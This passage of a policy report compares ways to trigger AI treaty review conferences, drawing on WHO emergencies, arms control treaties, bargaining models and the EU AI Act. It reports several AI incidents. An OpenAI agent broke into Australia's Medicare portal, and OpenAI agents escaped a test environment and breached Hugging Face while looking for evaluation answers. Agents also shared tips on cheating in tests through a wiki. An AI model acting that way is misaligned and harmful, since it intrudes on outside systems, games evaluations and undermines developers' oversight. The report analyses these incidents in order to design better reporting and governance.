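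Such a committee can meet quickly. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* records that the first one met about a new influenza virus by teleconference on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. Experts can also decide that an event is not an emergency. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* notes that WHO did not declare an emergency over MERS, a coronavirus that spread in the Middle East in 2012 and 2013, because the event did not meet the criteria.

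The usual criticism is that declarations come too late. WHO learned of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 and declared an emergency on 8 August, by which time nearly a thousand people had died in West Africa. Citing internal documents, the Associated Press later reported that senior WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* also blames the criteria, which give more weight to the current number of cases than to a country's need for outside help, so WHO can miss a threat until it has become an epidemic. The article proposes that WHO re-examine its criteria after every major emergency.

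With COVID-19, the disputed delay was only a week. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) is an account by one of the committee's fifteen members. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency. He declared one when it met again on 30 January. In that week, confirmed cases in WHO's daily reports rose from 581 to 7,818, though some of the increase probably came from wider testing. Many governments then did little until March, so an earlier declaration might not have changed much.

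WHO has also faced the opposite complaint. The 2009 influenza pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and WHO had kept the committee members' names secret. Critics in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. An outside review found no evidence of wrongdoing, and WHO now publishes the names. *From PHEIC to PHECs* reports continuing criticism of how WHO chooses the members, how they deliberate and how they apply the criteria.

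In July 2022, nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, and six supported it, but the Director-General declared one anyway. He declared a second in August 2024, a day after the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, issued its own continental alarm. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, reports a more basic objection, that a response should not start with a declaration.

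Some lateness follows from the definition, because an emergency must threaten other countries. When WHO declared one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026, allAfrica reported that the outbreak had spread to Uganda. Clearer criteria might help with borderline cases. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) studied how reliably the notification criteria pick out the right events, and concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training for the people who apply them could improve the results. Governments have since added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", through amendments that took effect in September 2025, according to allAfrica.

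An expert body also depends on governments that its decisions may embarrass. Switzerland's health minister told WHO's 2026 assembly that the organisation's budget had shrunk by about 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our ‘dangerous’ times* (2026). The United States, once WHO's largest funder, had announced its withdrawal and owed about $260 million. An AI treaty could still follow WHO's model, in which experts advise and one named official decides, to avoid waiting for a third or a majority of governments to act. But the expert body would need secure funding and a right to information from AI companies.

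### Can a rule do without a decider?

The health regulations also have a nearly automatic rule. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a government must report even a single case immediately, whatever the circumstances. This works because a laboratory can confirm the disease and because governments agreed in advance that one case is serious. The CFE Treaty's rule that a notice of withdrawal automatically triggers a conference works for a similar reason, since nobody can doubt that the depositary has received a letter.

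AI incidents are harder to define in this way. A treaty could try to count them, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already runs a public monitor that classifies them. One entry, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got into outside systems during tests. AI generated the summary, and the page carries a warning not to treat the information as the OECD's official view. If a treaty obliged its parties to meet after, say, ten such entries, whether they had to meet would depend largely on how the software separated one incident from the next.

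Definitions that refer to a model's intentions would be even harder to apply automatically. Britain's AISI has found that models hacked real systems during some tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), its researchers were not yet sure when one agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A rule about "unauthorised access to a government system" would avoid that question but also cover trivial cases.

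| Decider | Who can prevent a conference | Likely error | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single party | Nobody, once a party wants one | False triggers, including accusations against rivals | CFE Treaty |
| A share of the parties | A group large enough to withhold the requests needed | Missed triggers at high thresholds; false ones if a bloc can act alone | Partial Test Ban Treaty, one third |
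| Secretariat or expert body | The responsible official, or whoever controls the evidence | Late declarations | WHO, for health emergencies |
| Automatic rule | Whoever measures or reports the event | Serious events that fall outside the definition | CFE Treaty, on notice of withdrawal |

### Who knew what in two incidents of 2026

All four deciders depend on someone discovering the event and reporting it. This can take a long time, as it did after an OpenAI agent hacked into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. The portal held statistics, not patient histories, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal records. *Albanese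 calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in (by the US date), OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for tips from the public. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. The government told the public on 24 September.

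Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, quickly noticed the July attack on its systems. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, a few days after it happened, and reported it to the police. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in.

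Fuller explanations took longer. Fortune (2026) covered a detailed Hugging Face report in late July, and OpenAI published its own on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided not to stop the evaluation. Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier.

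| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI knew that its agent was responsible | By 12 August | By 21 July |
| Victim had been told or had noticed | 10 September | By 16 July |
| Public knew about the break-in | 24 September | 16 July |
| Public knew whose AI it was | 24 September | 21 July |
| Detailed account | 23 November, from government documents | Late July from Hugging Face; 26 August from OpenAI |

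Neither incident would necessarily justify a treaty conference, but the dates show what information each decider would have had. In the Medicare case, no government is known to have had the information before September, so a low threshold for requesting a conference would not have helped. OpenAI had it, but companies are not parties to treaties. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, those 84 days are about two thirds of a doubling period, and any deadline for opening a conference would start only after them.

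A conference requested on 16 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, could have met too soon. Under the CFE Treaty's 15-day rule, it would have opened by the end of the month, when the delegates would have had Hugging Face's account but not OpenAI's disclosure of the earlier warnings. The BWC's 60-day limit would have let it open as late as mid-September, when they would have had both. So a treaty might allow a short meeting at once to demand information, with the conference on changing the rules held later.

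### Reasons to hide, exaggerate or stay below the line

Governments have hidden outbreaks from WHO for much the same reason that companies may hide AI incidents. David Heymann, a former senior WHO official, says in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* that some states failed to report diseases under the original 1969 health regulations, in part to avoid trade and travel restrictions that would hurt their economies. An honest report hurt the reporting country, while the benefits went mostly to other countries.

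An AI company that discloses an incident risks its reputation, lawsuits and perhaps a new treaty rule. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes an incident that OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. For about two months, its agents used a nearly abandoned programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests, and made more than 15,000 edits. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That argument is partly fair, but two members of the US Congress had already asked OpenAI about similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

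The company can also influence what outside investigators find. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine the Hugging Face attack. It limited the review to roughly the week of the break-in and gave the researchers a few days in its offices. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to consider how hard they can press a company without losing access to it. A treaty's expert body would have the same problem if it needed a company's permission to examine models and records.

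Exaggeration is the opposite risk, and it is greatest where one request is enough to call a conference. A government that is behind in AI may request one to try to slow down the leaders, and a company may have commercial reasons to describe a rival's accident as a general emergency. Russia's 2007 request for a conference on the CFE Treaty shows that the complaint behind a request doesn't have to be new.

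Fixed thresholds also give companies and governments a reason to stay just below them. A developer could report a model's score at a lower reasoning setting, or describe one large incident as several small ones. Reporting deadlines can be manipulated too. WHO's 24 hours begin when a government has assessed the event, so a government that wants more time can delay the assessment. A treaty can counter some of this by relying on several measures, as WHO does, and by requiring companies to report results that come close to a threshold.

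### Reporting duties, whistleblowers and limits on requests

The most obvious remedy is a duty to report. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. Australia plans a similar duty. In November 2026 its government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing and said the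 company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have removed less than half of the delay in the Medicare case. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, and a two-day limit by almost four. But nearly eight weeks had already passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in. To shorten that earlier delay, a law or treaty would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run and keep records that others can check.

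Penalties need to be set carefully, because heavy ones for the incident itself give companies more reason not to report it. Australia seems to have recognised this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report in time.

Reports required by national rules do not automatically reach a treaty's other parties. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when. A government that hosts a leading AI company may prefer to keep such a report to itself, so the treaty would have to require governments to pass reports to its secretariat, perhaps in confidence.

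Whistleblowers give the secretariat a source that neither the company nor its government controls. In the wiki case, the public learned what had happened from employees who spoke to Reuters and from independent researchers who studied the site's edits. WHO's regulations, as revised in 2005, let it consider reports from unofficial sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. An AI secretariat with the same power could act on an employee's message without first proving it. The employee would still need protection under national law, which a treaty can require countries to provide.

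To discourage exaggeration, a treaty can filter requests or limit how often a party may repeat them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a related filter for surprise inspections, which any party can demand of another. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection within twelve hours by a three-quarters vote if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. In cases of abuse, the council can also consider making the requesting state pay. No party has ever demanded such an inspection, so the filter is untested. Its design suits a single-party trigger, because the accused state and its allies would need a very large majority to block a request.

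A limit on repeat requests could bar a party from asking again about the same event for six months, or require it to find a second sponsor after calling a conference for no good reason. The COVID-19 committee's experience suggests that such a bar should not be absolute. The committee considered the same outbreak twice within eight days and changed its advice, and a six-month bar would have stopped the second meeting. A safer version would let a party ask again at any time if it has new evidence. The treaty would then have to name someone, such as the head of the secretariat, to decide whether the evidence is new.

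## How does the timing rule shape the agenda and the bargaining?

A party that has to wait six months before requesting another conference has a reason to accept what it can get at this one. Timing rules also influence when governments start preparing, which issues they link and how long they hold out. Political scientists have cited these effects in arguing for both fixed review dates and event-triggered reviews, but most of their evidence comes from international institutions in general, and little of it concerns review clauses.

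### Why a conspicuous date can help

Governments do a lot of work before they negotiate a change to an international agreement. They have to study the problem, settle disputes between ministries and often obtain a mandate from the cabinet. In the introduction to a book on environmental institutions, Manulak (2022) argues that most of this work is wasted unless many other governments do it at the same time. He compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who doubts that the others will cooperate settles for a rabbit.

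Suppose a reform would be worth 10 to each of twelve states, and preparing costs each state 4. Preparing is worthwhile only if the reform has more than a 40% chance of success. If the reform needs all twelve to prepare, and each state believes that every other state is 90% likely to do so, the chance that all eleven others prepare is 0.9¹¹, or 31%, so nobody prepares, although everybody wants the reform. If a well-known review date raises the likelihood for each state from 90% to 95%, the chance becomes 57% and preparing makes sense.

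Manulak calls such a date a temporal focal point. His shorter article, *What’ll it take to Reform the United Nations* (Manulak, 2022), lists three characteristics of such a date: it falls within a definite period, everyone concerned notices it, and it is unusual.

His evidence comes from archives and dozens of interviews on the history of the UN's environmental institutions. More than a third of the global environmental conventions that governments concluded over about fifty years came in two two-year periods, one in the early 1970s and one in the early 1990s. That is about six times the rate in the other years.

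The phases coincided with the Stockholm conference of 1972 and the Rio Earth Summit of 1992. Manulak found no sudden deterioration in the environment that would explain either. The Rio summit was held in 1992 mainly because that year marked Stockholm's twentieth anniversary. Most of the problems on its agenda had been developing for at least a decade, and the proposed solutions had been prominent for at least five years.

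He also studied two occasions when reform failed. In 1987 the UN General Assembly received the report of the Brundtland Commission, which popularised the idea of sustainable development. Governments broadly supported its recommendations but had no clear timetable for acting on them, so they bargained cautiously and changed little until 1992. The 1982 Nairobi conference, held on Stockholm's tenth anniversary, attracted plenty of attention, but the United States, Britain and other leading states thought the existing institutions were good enough. A date can help governments act only if they already want to, which is consistent with the NPT deadlocks of 2022 and 2026.

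The clustering is striking, but its cause is less certain. A series of environmental disasters had raised public concern before Stockholm, and the Cold War ended shortly before Rio. Either could have led to a large conference and new treaties regardless of the calendar. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also falls outside both phases, even though its parties have been unusually good at updating their rules.

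A regular review does not easily meet the third condition, because a conference held every five years is not unusual. Manulak thought the UN's planned Summit of the Future would have a similar problem and would not easily stand out if it took place alongside the leaders' annual meetings in New York. The summit met there in September 2024 and adopted a Pact for the Future, but it did not amend the UN Charter.

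The NPT's 1995 conference was an exception because the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, extending the treaty was a priority for many parties, and they adopted a package of four key decisions. No later NPT conference has faced an expiry date.

In Manulak's account, wars and other shocks can also have this effect, and they are powerful partly because they make everyone pay attention at the same moment. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, for example, drew attention to damage from chemicals that industry had been using for decades. Gradual change has no such moment, so a date should help most there. By this reasoning, scheduled review matters most for a treaty on general AI capabilities, which have improved fairly steadily. But shocks don't reliably lead to reform either. Manulak notes that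 neither the financial crisis of 2008 nor the COVID-19 pandemic produced a major change in international institutions.

### Learning who gains

A limited term can also make governments more willing to sign an agreement. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two states that expect to gain from cooperation but don't know how an agreement will divide the gains in practice.

Each state first names the division it expects. If the two match, the states choose between one agreement lasting two periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between; otherwise, there is no agreement. After the first period, both see how they have fared and revise their beliefs. If they renegotiate, they adjust the terms to restore the division they originally intended. Renegotiating reduces payoffs, as does breaking the agreement. Both states dislike risk, so they will accept some loss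 to avoid getting stuck with a bad share.

The more uncertain the states are about the agreement's effects, the more a renegotiation is worth to them. Noise, which is variation in the results that has nothing to do with the agreement, reduces that value. A coffee exporter's income might fall because its export quota is too small or because frost killed the trees, and if the parties can't tell which, they don't know how to correct the quota.

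A simplified calculation shows how the two effects combine. Let A be the variance of the agreement's unknown effect on a state's share, and N the variance of the noise in one year's results. If both follow a normal distribution and the parties wait T years before renegotiating, then

share of the uncertainty resolved = A / (A + N/T)

With A = 4 and N = 12, one year of experience resolves a quarter of the uncertainty, three years resolve half, and twelve years resolve 80%. If the results are noisy, the parties may therefore learn very little from an early review.

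This is a problem for agreements on AI, because the technology will keep changing while the evidence accumulates. By the third year, much of the first year's experience would concern systems that few people still use. In Koremenos's model, the parties can resolve their uncertainty once and may then be ready to make the agreement permanent, but with AI, new uncertainty would keep arising.

Her main case is the NPT. When negotiators wrote it in the 1960s, governments did not know which states would join, how much security the treaty would bring, or what it would do to their nuclear industries. Some feared it would hinder European integration. They limited the treaty to 25 years and arranged reviews to take stock. The fear about European integration proved groundless, other doubts faded, and in 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent.

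The NPT fits the idea of a trial period well, but the parties never renegotiated its terms. Bargaining power also mattered. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on how the treaty became permanent, says that the United States originally wanted an indefinite treaty. The United States feared that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, would block the extension. Because the treaty's term was running out, those countries could ask for something in return for extending it. Koremenos's model leaves out this effect because its renegotiations reflect only what the parties have learned.

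Coffee is a better example of actual renegotiation. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) explains that Brazil and Colombia wanted the 1962 International Coffee Agreement to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. Both sides could accept quotas that lasted only a few years. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

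Koremenos has also tested the theory on a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004. One team of coders judged how uncertain the parties' situation was, and a separate team recorded what the agreements said. She classifies 60% of the agreements as made under high uncertainty and reports strong support for the prediction that these are more likely to have a limited term. This is good evidence that governments choose limited terms when they are unsure, but it doesn't show that limited terms keep rules up to date.

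### When learning breaks up an agreement

In Koremenos's model, a state that discovers it has a bad deal can correct the deal. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that a state can leave but not correct.

Two states consider an agreement that will favour one of them, but neither knows which. While the agreement lasts, the favoured state receives rewards at random times, such as rulings in its favour in trade disputes. The other receives nothing. Either can leave at any time and collect a safe income, s, and the agreement then ends for both. Let h be the value of a reward, λ the average number of rewards a year, and p the probability, on which both states agree, that the first state is the favoured one. In the simplest version, where λ is the same whichever state is favoured, the first state stays as long as pλh is at least s, and the second as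 long as (1 − p)λh is at least s. The agreement therefore survives only while

s/(λh) ≤ p ≤ 1 − s/(λh)

Suppose each state earns 1 a year outside the agreement (s = 1), and the agreement yields an average of 3 a year (λh = 3), all of it to the state it favours. Both states will join only if p, the probability that the agreement favours the first state, is between one third and two thirds. If both think that probability is 70%, the second state refuses to join, even though together they expect to earn 3 a year under the agreement and only 2 without it. If they do start, the first reward reveals which state the agreement favours, and the other leaves.

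Some worthwhile agreements therefore never begin, and others end too early. None lasts too long, because under the model's assumptions the two states always earn more in total while they cooperate.

Bowen and her co-authors find that slow rulings can be an advantage. If an agreement also benefits people outside it while it lasts, and those benefits are given enough weight, it is best to keep the states uncertain for as long as possible, provided the states still expect to gain enough to join.

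The paper illustrates the model with the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which decided appeals in trade disputes from 1995. The original agreement was vague about when a country could use certain protective tariffs. The United States learned from a series of rulings that the Appellate Body usually decided against it on this point, and disabled the body in 2019. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, and it involves court rulings rather than treaty reviews.

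Even so, the two models together suggest that those designing a review should consider whether the conference can act on what it finds. Suppose a review of an AI treaty shows that its limits hurt one country's companies much more than another's. That finding can help keep the treaty together if the conference can change the limits or compensate the loser, but it may give the loser a reason to leave if the conference can only publish it.

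### Attention comes in bursts

The case for event triggers starts from the fact that governments can attend to only a few issues at once. They ignore most problems for long periods and then deal with one intensively. As a result, policy stays much the same for years and then changes a great deal in a short time, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium. *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex* describes this pattern in forty years of international energy institutions, which went through periods of stasis and periods of innovation.

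Sudden, rare and harmful events, which researchers call focusing events, can start a burst. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a survey of this research, explains that they can expose a failure, mobilise people who want it put right and open a "window of opportunity" for changing policy, but that they work differently at different times and in different fields.

Many such events never reach political leaders. Alexandrova's *Upsetting the agenda* uses data from several sources, covering more than two decades, to examine which crises outside the European Union its heads of government took up at meetings of the European Council. It finds that both humanitarian considerations and the EU's geopolitical interests influenced which crises leaders prioritized, and that man-made incidents were among the events more likely to reach the agenda.

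An event trigger could correct part of this selection by obliging governments to meet even about an incident in a country that the major powers don't care about, though it could not make those powers interested. Alexandrova's study is about what leaders discuss, and a crisis can take up a whole summit without changing any rule.

Manulak's two phases of treaty-making are among the clearest bursts of change on record, and both came around conferences that governments had planned well in advance. Such bursts therefore don't show that event-triggered reviews work better than scheduled ones. To test that, researchers would have to compare scheduled and triggered conferences held under similar political pressure, which would be difficult because on-demand conferences are so rare.

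### Trades and hostages

The parties to a scheduled review usually discuss the whole treaty, so they can trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. The table shows a made-up example with two states that must decide by consensus. Each number is what a state gains or loses compared with no decision.

| Proposal | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for AI models | +5 | −2 |
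| Wider access to AI chips | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |
| Both, plus a sentence blaming B for a war | +4 | −1 |

If state A wants safety tests and state B wants wider access to chips, each might veto the other's proposal on its own but accept the two as a package. Arab states made a trade of this kind at the 1995 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, where they accepted the treaty's permanent extension alongside a resolution on the Middle East. Negotiators would have had less to trade if the conference had been confined to one subject.

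In the last row, the sentence about the grievance leaves State B worse off overall, so B blocks the whole package. State A should drop the sentence, since 3 is better than nothing. It may refuse because it expects B to give in, or because its own voters would rather see no agreement than a retreat. State A loses less by refusing when the package is worth little, as with the stripped-down NPT draft of 2026.

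A broad text also gives delegates more to object to. If each of twenty subjects independently has a 95% chance of satisfying everyone, a single document covering all twenty has about a 36% chance. If the parties decided each subject separately, most would pass, but the parties could not trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another.

Conferences can also reach partial consensus, which is how UNIDIR describes the results of 1995 and 2010. The parties could not agree on everything, but skilful diplomacy and flexible procedure let them adopt the parts that mattered most to them. This depends on governments being willing to adopt some parts without the rest, as the failed attempt to rescue seven paragraphs in 2026 showed.

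Governments can also move a blocked subject to another forum. The European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* points out that states put their political effort elsewhere when NPT reviews stall. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up separate negotiations on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and every country in the region except Israel has taken part. At the next NPT conference, the zone no longer prevented agreement, but a different regional conflict did. A review with a broad agenda remains open to other disputes after one is moved elsewhere.

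### Who writes the question

A narrow agenda keeps some of these disputes out, but it gives more power to whoever drafts it. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal could have led to at least three conferences. Australia might have asked for one on how quickly companies must report incidents. The American government might have preferred to discuss the security of public websites, while a third country could have presented the case as evidence that developers can't control their agents. Each conference would have started from the same facts, but would probably have led to different remedies and put different governments on the defensive.

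The drafter's advantage is greatest when the existing rule looks bad. Suppose rules are rated from 0 to 10 for strictness. The government whose vote decides the outcome wants a 4, and the government that called the conference wants a 10. If the current rule is at 0 and the vote is a simple yes or no, the deciding government will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is. If the current rule is at 3, it will accept only up to 5. An incident that convinces everyone that the rules are much too weak therefore lets the drafter ask for more. Delegates at a treaty conference can propose changes to a draft, so 8 is an upper limit, but on the last night they often face a choice between one text and no agreement.

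A conference called after an incident is also likely to focus on preventing a repeat. The extraordinary meeting after Fukushima understandably dealt largely with natural hazards and emergency planning, but the next major threat to a nuclear plant came from the Russian army at Zaporizhzhia.

A wider agenda lets delegates address dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Delegates adopted the ban on blinding lasers at a CCW conference that France had sought because of landmines. If a rule had limited the conference to the issue that prompted it, they would have needed a separate conference to address lasers.

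Even a narrow rule may not keep an agenda narrow, as Russia's six proposals at the 2007 CFE conference showed.

### What governments and companies do before the date

Negotiators often save their concessions for the end. Manulak argues that they are even more guarded when there is no deadline, because the other side can accept an early concession and wait for another. A deadline lets both sides plan a series of concessions leading up to it. Experiments by the management scholar Connie Gersick support part of this. Her groups made little progress in the first half of their allotted time, then abandoned their old approach and advanced rapidly, and sped up again as the deadline approached. But these were small groups with a shared task, and no member had a veto.

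A recurring review is a weaker deadline than a one-time review, because there will always be another. Suppose a state can have a deal worth 60 now or hold out for one worth 100 at the next conference, with nothing if that fails. If each year's delay reduces a deal's value to the state by 5%, under a five-year cycle it should hold out only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 78%. If the parties meet every year, the threshold falls to about 63%. Frequent reviews shorten the wait for a new rule, but they also make holding out more attractive. No one has measured the size of this effect in treaty reviews. It can't be overwhelming, since the Montreal Protocol's parties met every year and still tightened their limits quickly.

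A known date also gives outsiders time to organise. Manulak sees this mainly as a benefit, because campaigners, researchers and businesses can tell governments things about the governments' own interests that they would not otherwise learn. But companies that oppose a rule can prepare just as well as its supporters, and if the rule will expire without a new decision, they only have to lobby for delay. An unexpected event leaves much less time to prepare, which favours whoever already has a proposal ready.

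The more serious worry about fixed dates is that they encourage developers to act before the rules change. Nuclear testing is a partial precedent. In 1995 the NPT's parties set 1996 as the deadline for finishing a comprehensive test ban. France carried out six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996, China continued testing until July, and both signed the finished treaty that September. They were hurrying to finish testing before a ban they expected to accept, which gave them a stronger motive than a review that might change nothing would.

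AI companies' incentive to rush before a review would depend on whether new limits applied to models they had already released. If existing models were exempt, a company that expected stricter rules at the next review would have good reason to finish its most capable model before then. An event trigger gives companies no date to plan around until someone calls a conference, but they could still hurry in the weeks or months before it opened. Applying new rules to existing models would remove much of the benefit of rushing, except where a company had already published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), because nobody can recall all the copies.

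## How are today's AI rules and institutions reviewed?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets more review dates than any of the arms control treaties. The Act is an EU law rather than a treaty. It applies directly in all 27 member states, and the EU can change it without ratification by national parliaments. It therefore shows how scheduled review works without ratification, which is one of the slowest steps in changing a treaty.

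### The EU's timetable

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. Annex III lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, grouped into eight areas, including employment and law enforcement. Companies that sell AI for those uses must meet extra requirements.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review different parts of the Act at different intervals. The table follows the text of the European Commission's *Article 112*.

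| What the Commission reviews | First deadline | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and high-risk uses | Yearly from August 2024 | Every year |
| The eight high-risk areas, transparency duties and supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | 2 August 2028 | Every three years |
| Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
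| The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the largest models | 2 August 2028 | No repeat |
| The whole Act | 2 August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | No repeat |

The Article contains no event trigger. However, it requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of developments in technology, so the Commission can choose to act between reviews.

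The procedure after a review depends on whether the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses needs changing. To add a ban, the Commission must propose legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must adopt it. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses itself through a delegated act. According to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

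This power is the nearest EU equivalent of a Montreal Protocol adjustment, with similar limits. A new high-risk use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area requires legislation, much as adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can revoke it at any time.

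### The first yearly review

The Commission adopted its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that officials consulted governments in May and June 2025 and the public in June and July 2025. They also went through 3,791 incidents in the OECD's public monitor, stopping at 31 May 2025 to leave enough time for the analysis. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubled almost three times between that cut-off and the review's adoption.

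Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The officials looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents, and roughly two thirds of those concerned practices that were banned or might need to be. The monitor provides only short summaries, so the officials often could not tell whether the Act covered an incident, and they avoided giving exact proportions.

They identified one probable gap in the bans. The existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child abuse, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The Commission listed several other subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, AI-assisted fraud and emotion recognition at borders. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that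 could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that other EU laws probably covered this, but added it to the list. Such a ban would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since OpenAI had not built those models to spread malware.

On most other points the Commission thought it was too early for a fuller evaluation, and most of the governments it consulted agreed. The bans had applied only since February 2025, the rules for enforcing them were not due to start until August 2026, and the high-risk requirements did not yet apply. When yearly reviews are timed from a law's entry into force, the first few can therefore come before there is much to review.

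The next evaluation may have the same problem. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for the uses in Annex III to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, but it did not change the review dates. The Commission will therefore have only eight months of experience with the Annex III requirements when it must report on whether the annex's eight areas need changing. That report is due the day the product rules begin to apply.

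### How the EU added two bans

The EU closed the gap on sexual images within weeks of the Commission's report. The Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Suppliers break the ban if they intended their system to produce such material, or if they have not taken reasonable precautions against such output when it is foreseeable and reproducible. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

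The Omnibus mentions the Commission's duty to keep the bans under review, but the yearly review probably contributed little, because the Parliament voted only 27 days after the Commission adopted its report and a scandal had already made the subject urgent. In early January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were generating sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale and posting them on the social network X.

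By then the EU was already working on the Omnibus, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Legislators could add the bans while they negotiated, so the EU could go from a public scandal to an applicable rule in about eleven months. The Act itself had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The EU has no rule that obliges it to act after an AI incident. It didn't need one in this case, but the next incident may come when no suitable bill is open.

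### Changing the compute threshold

The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

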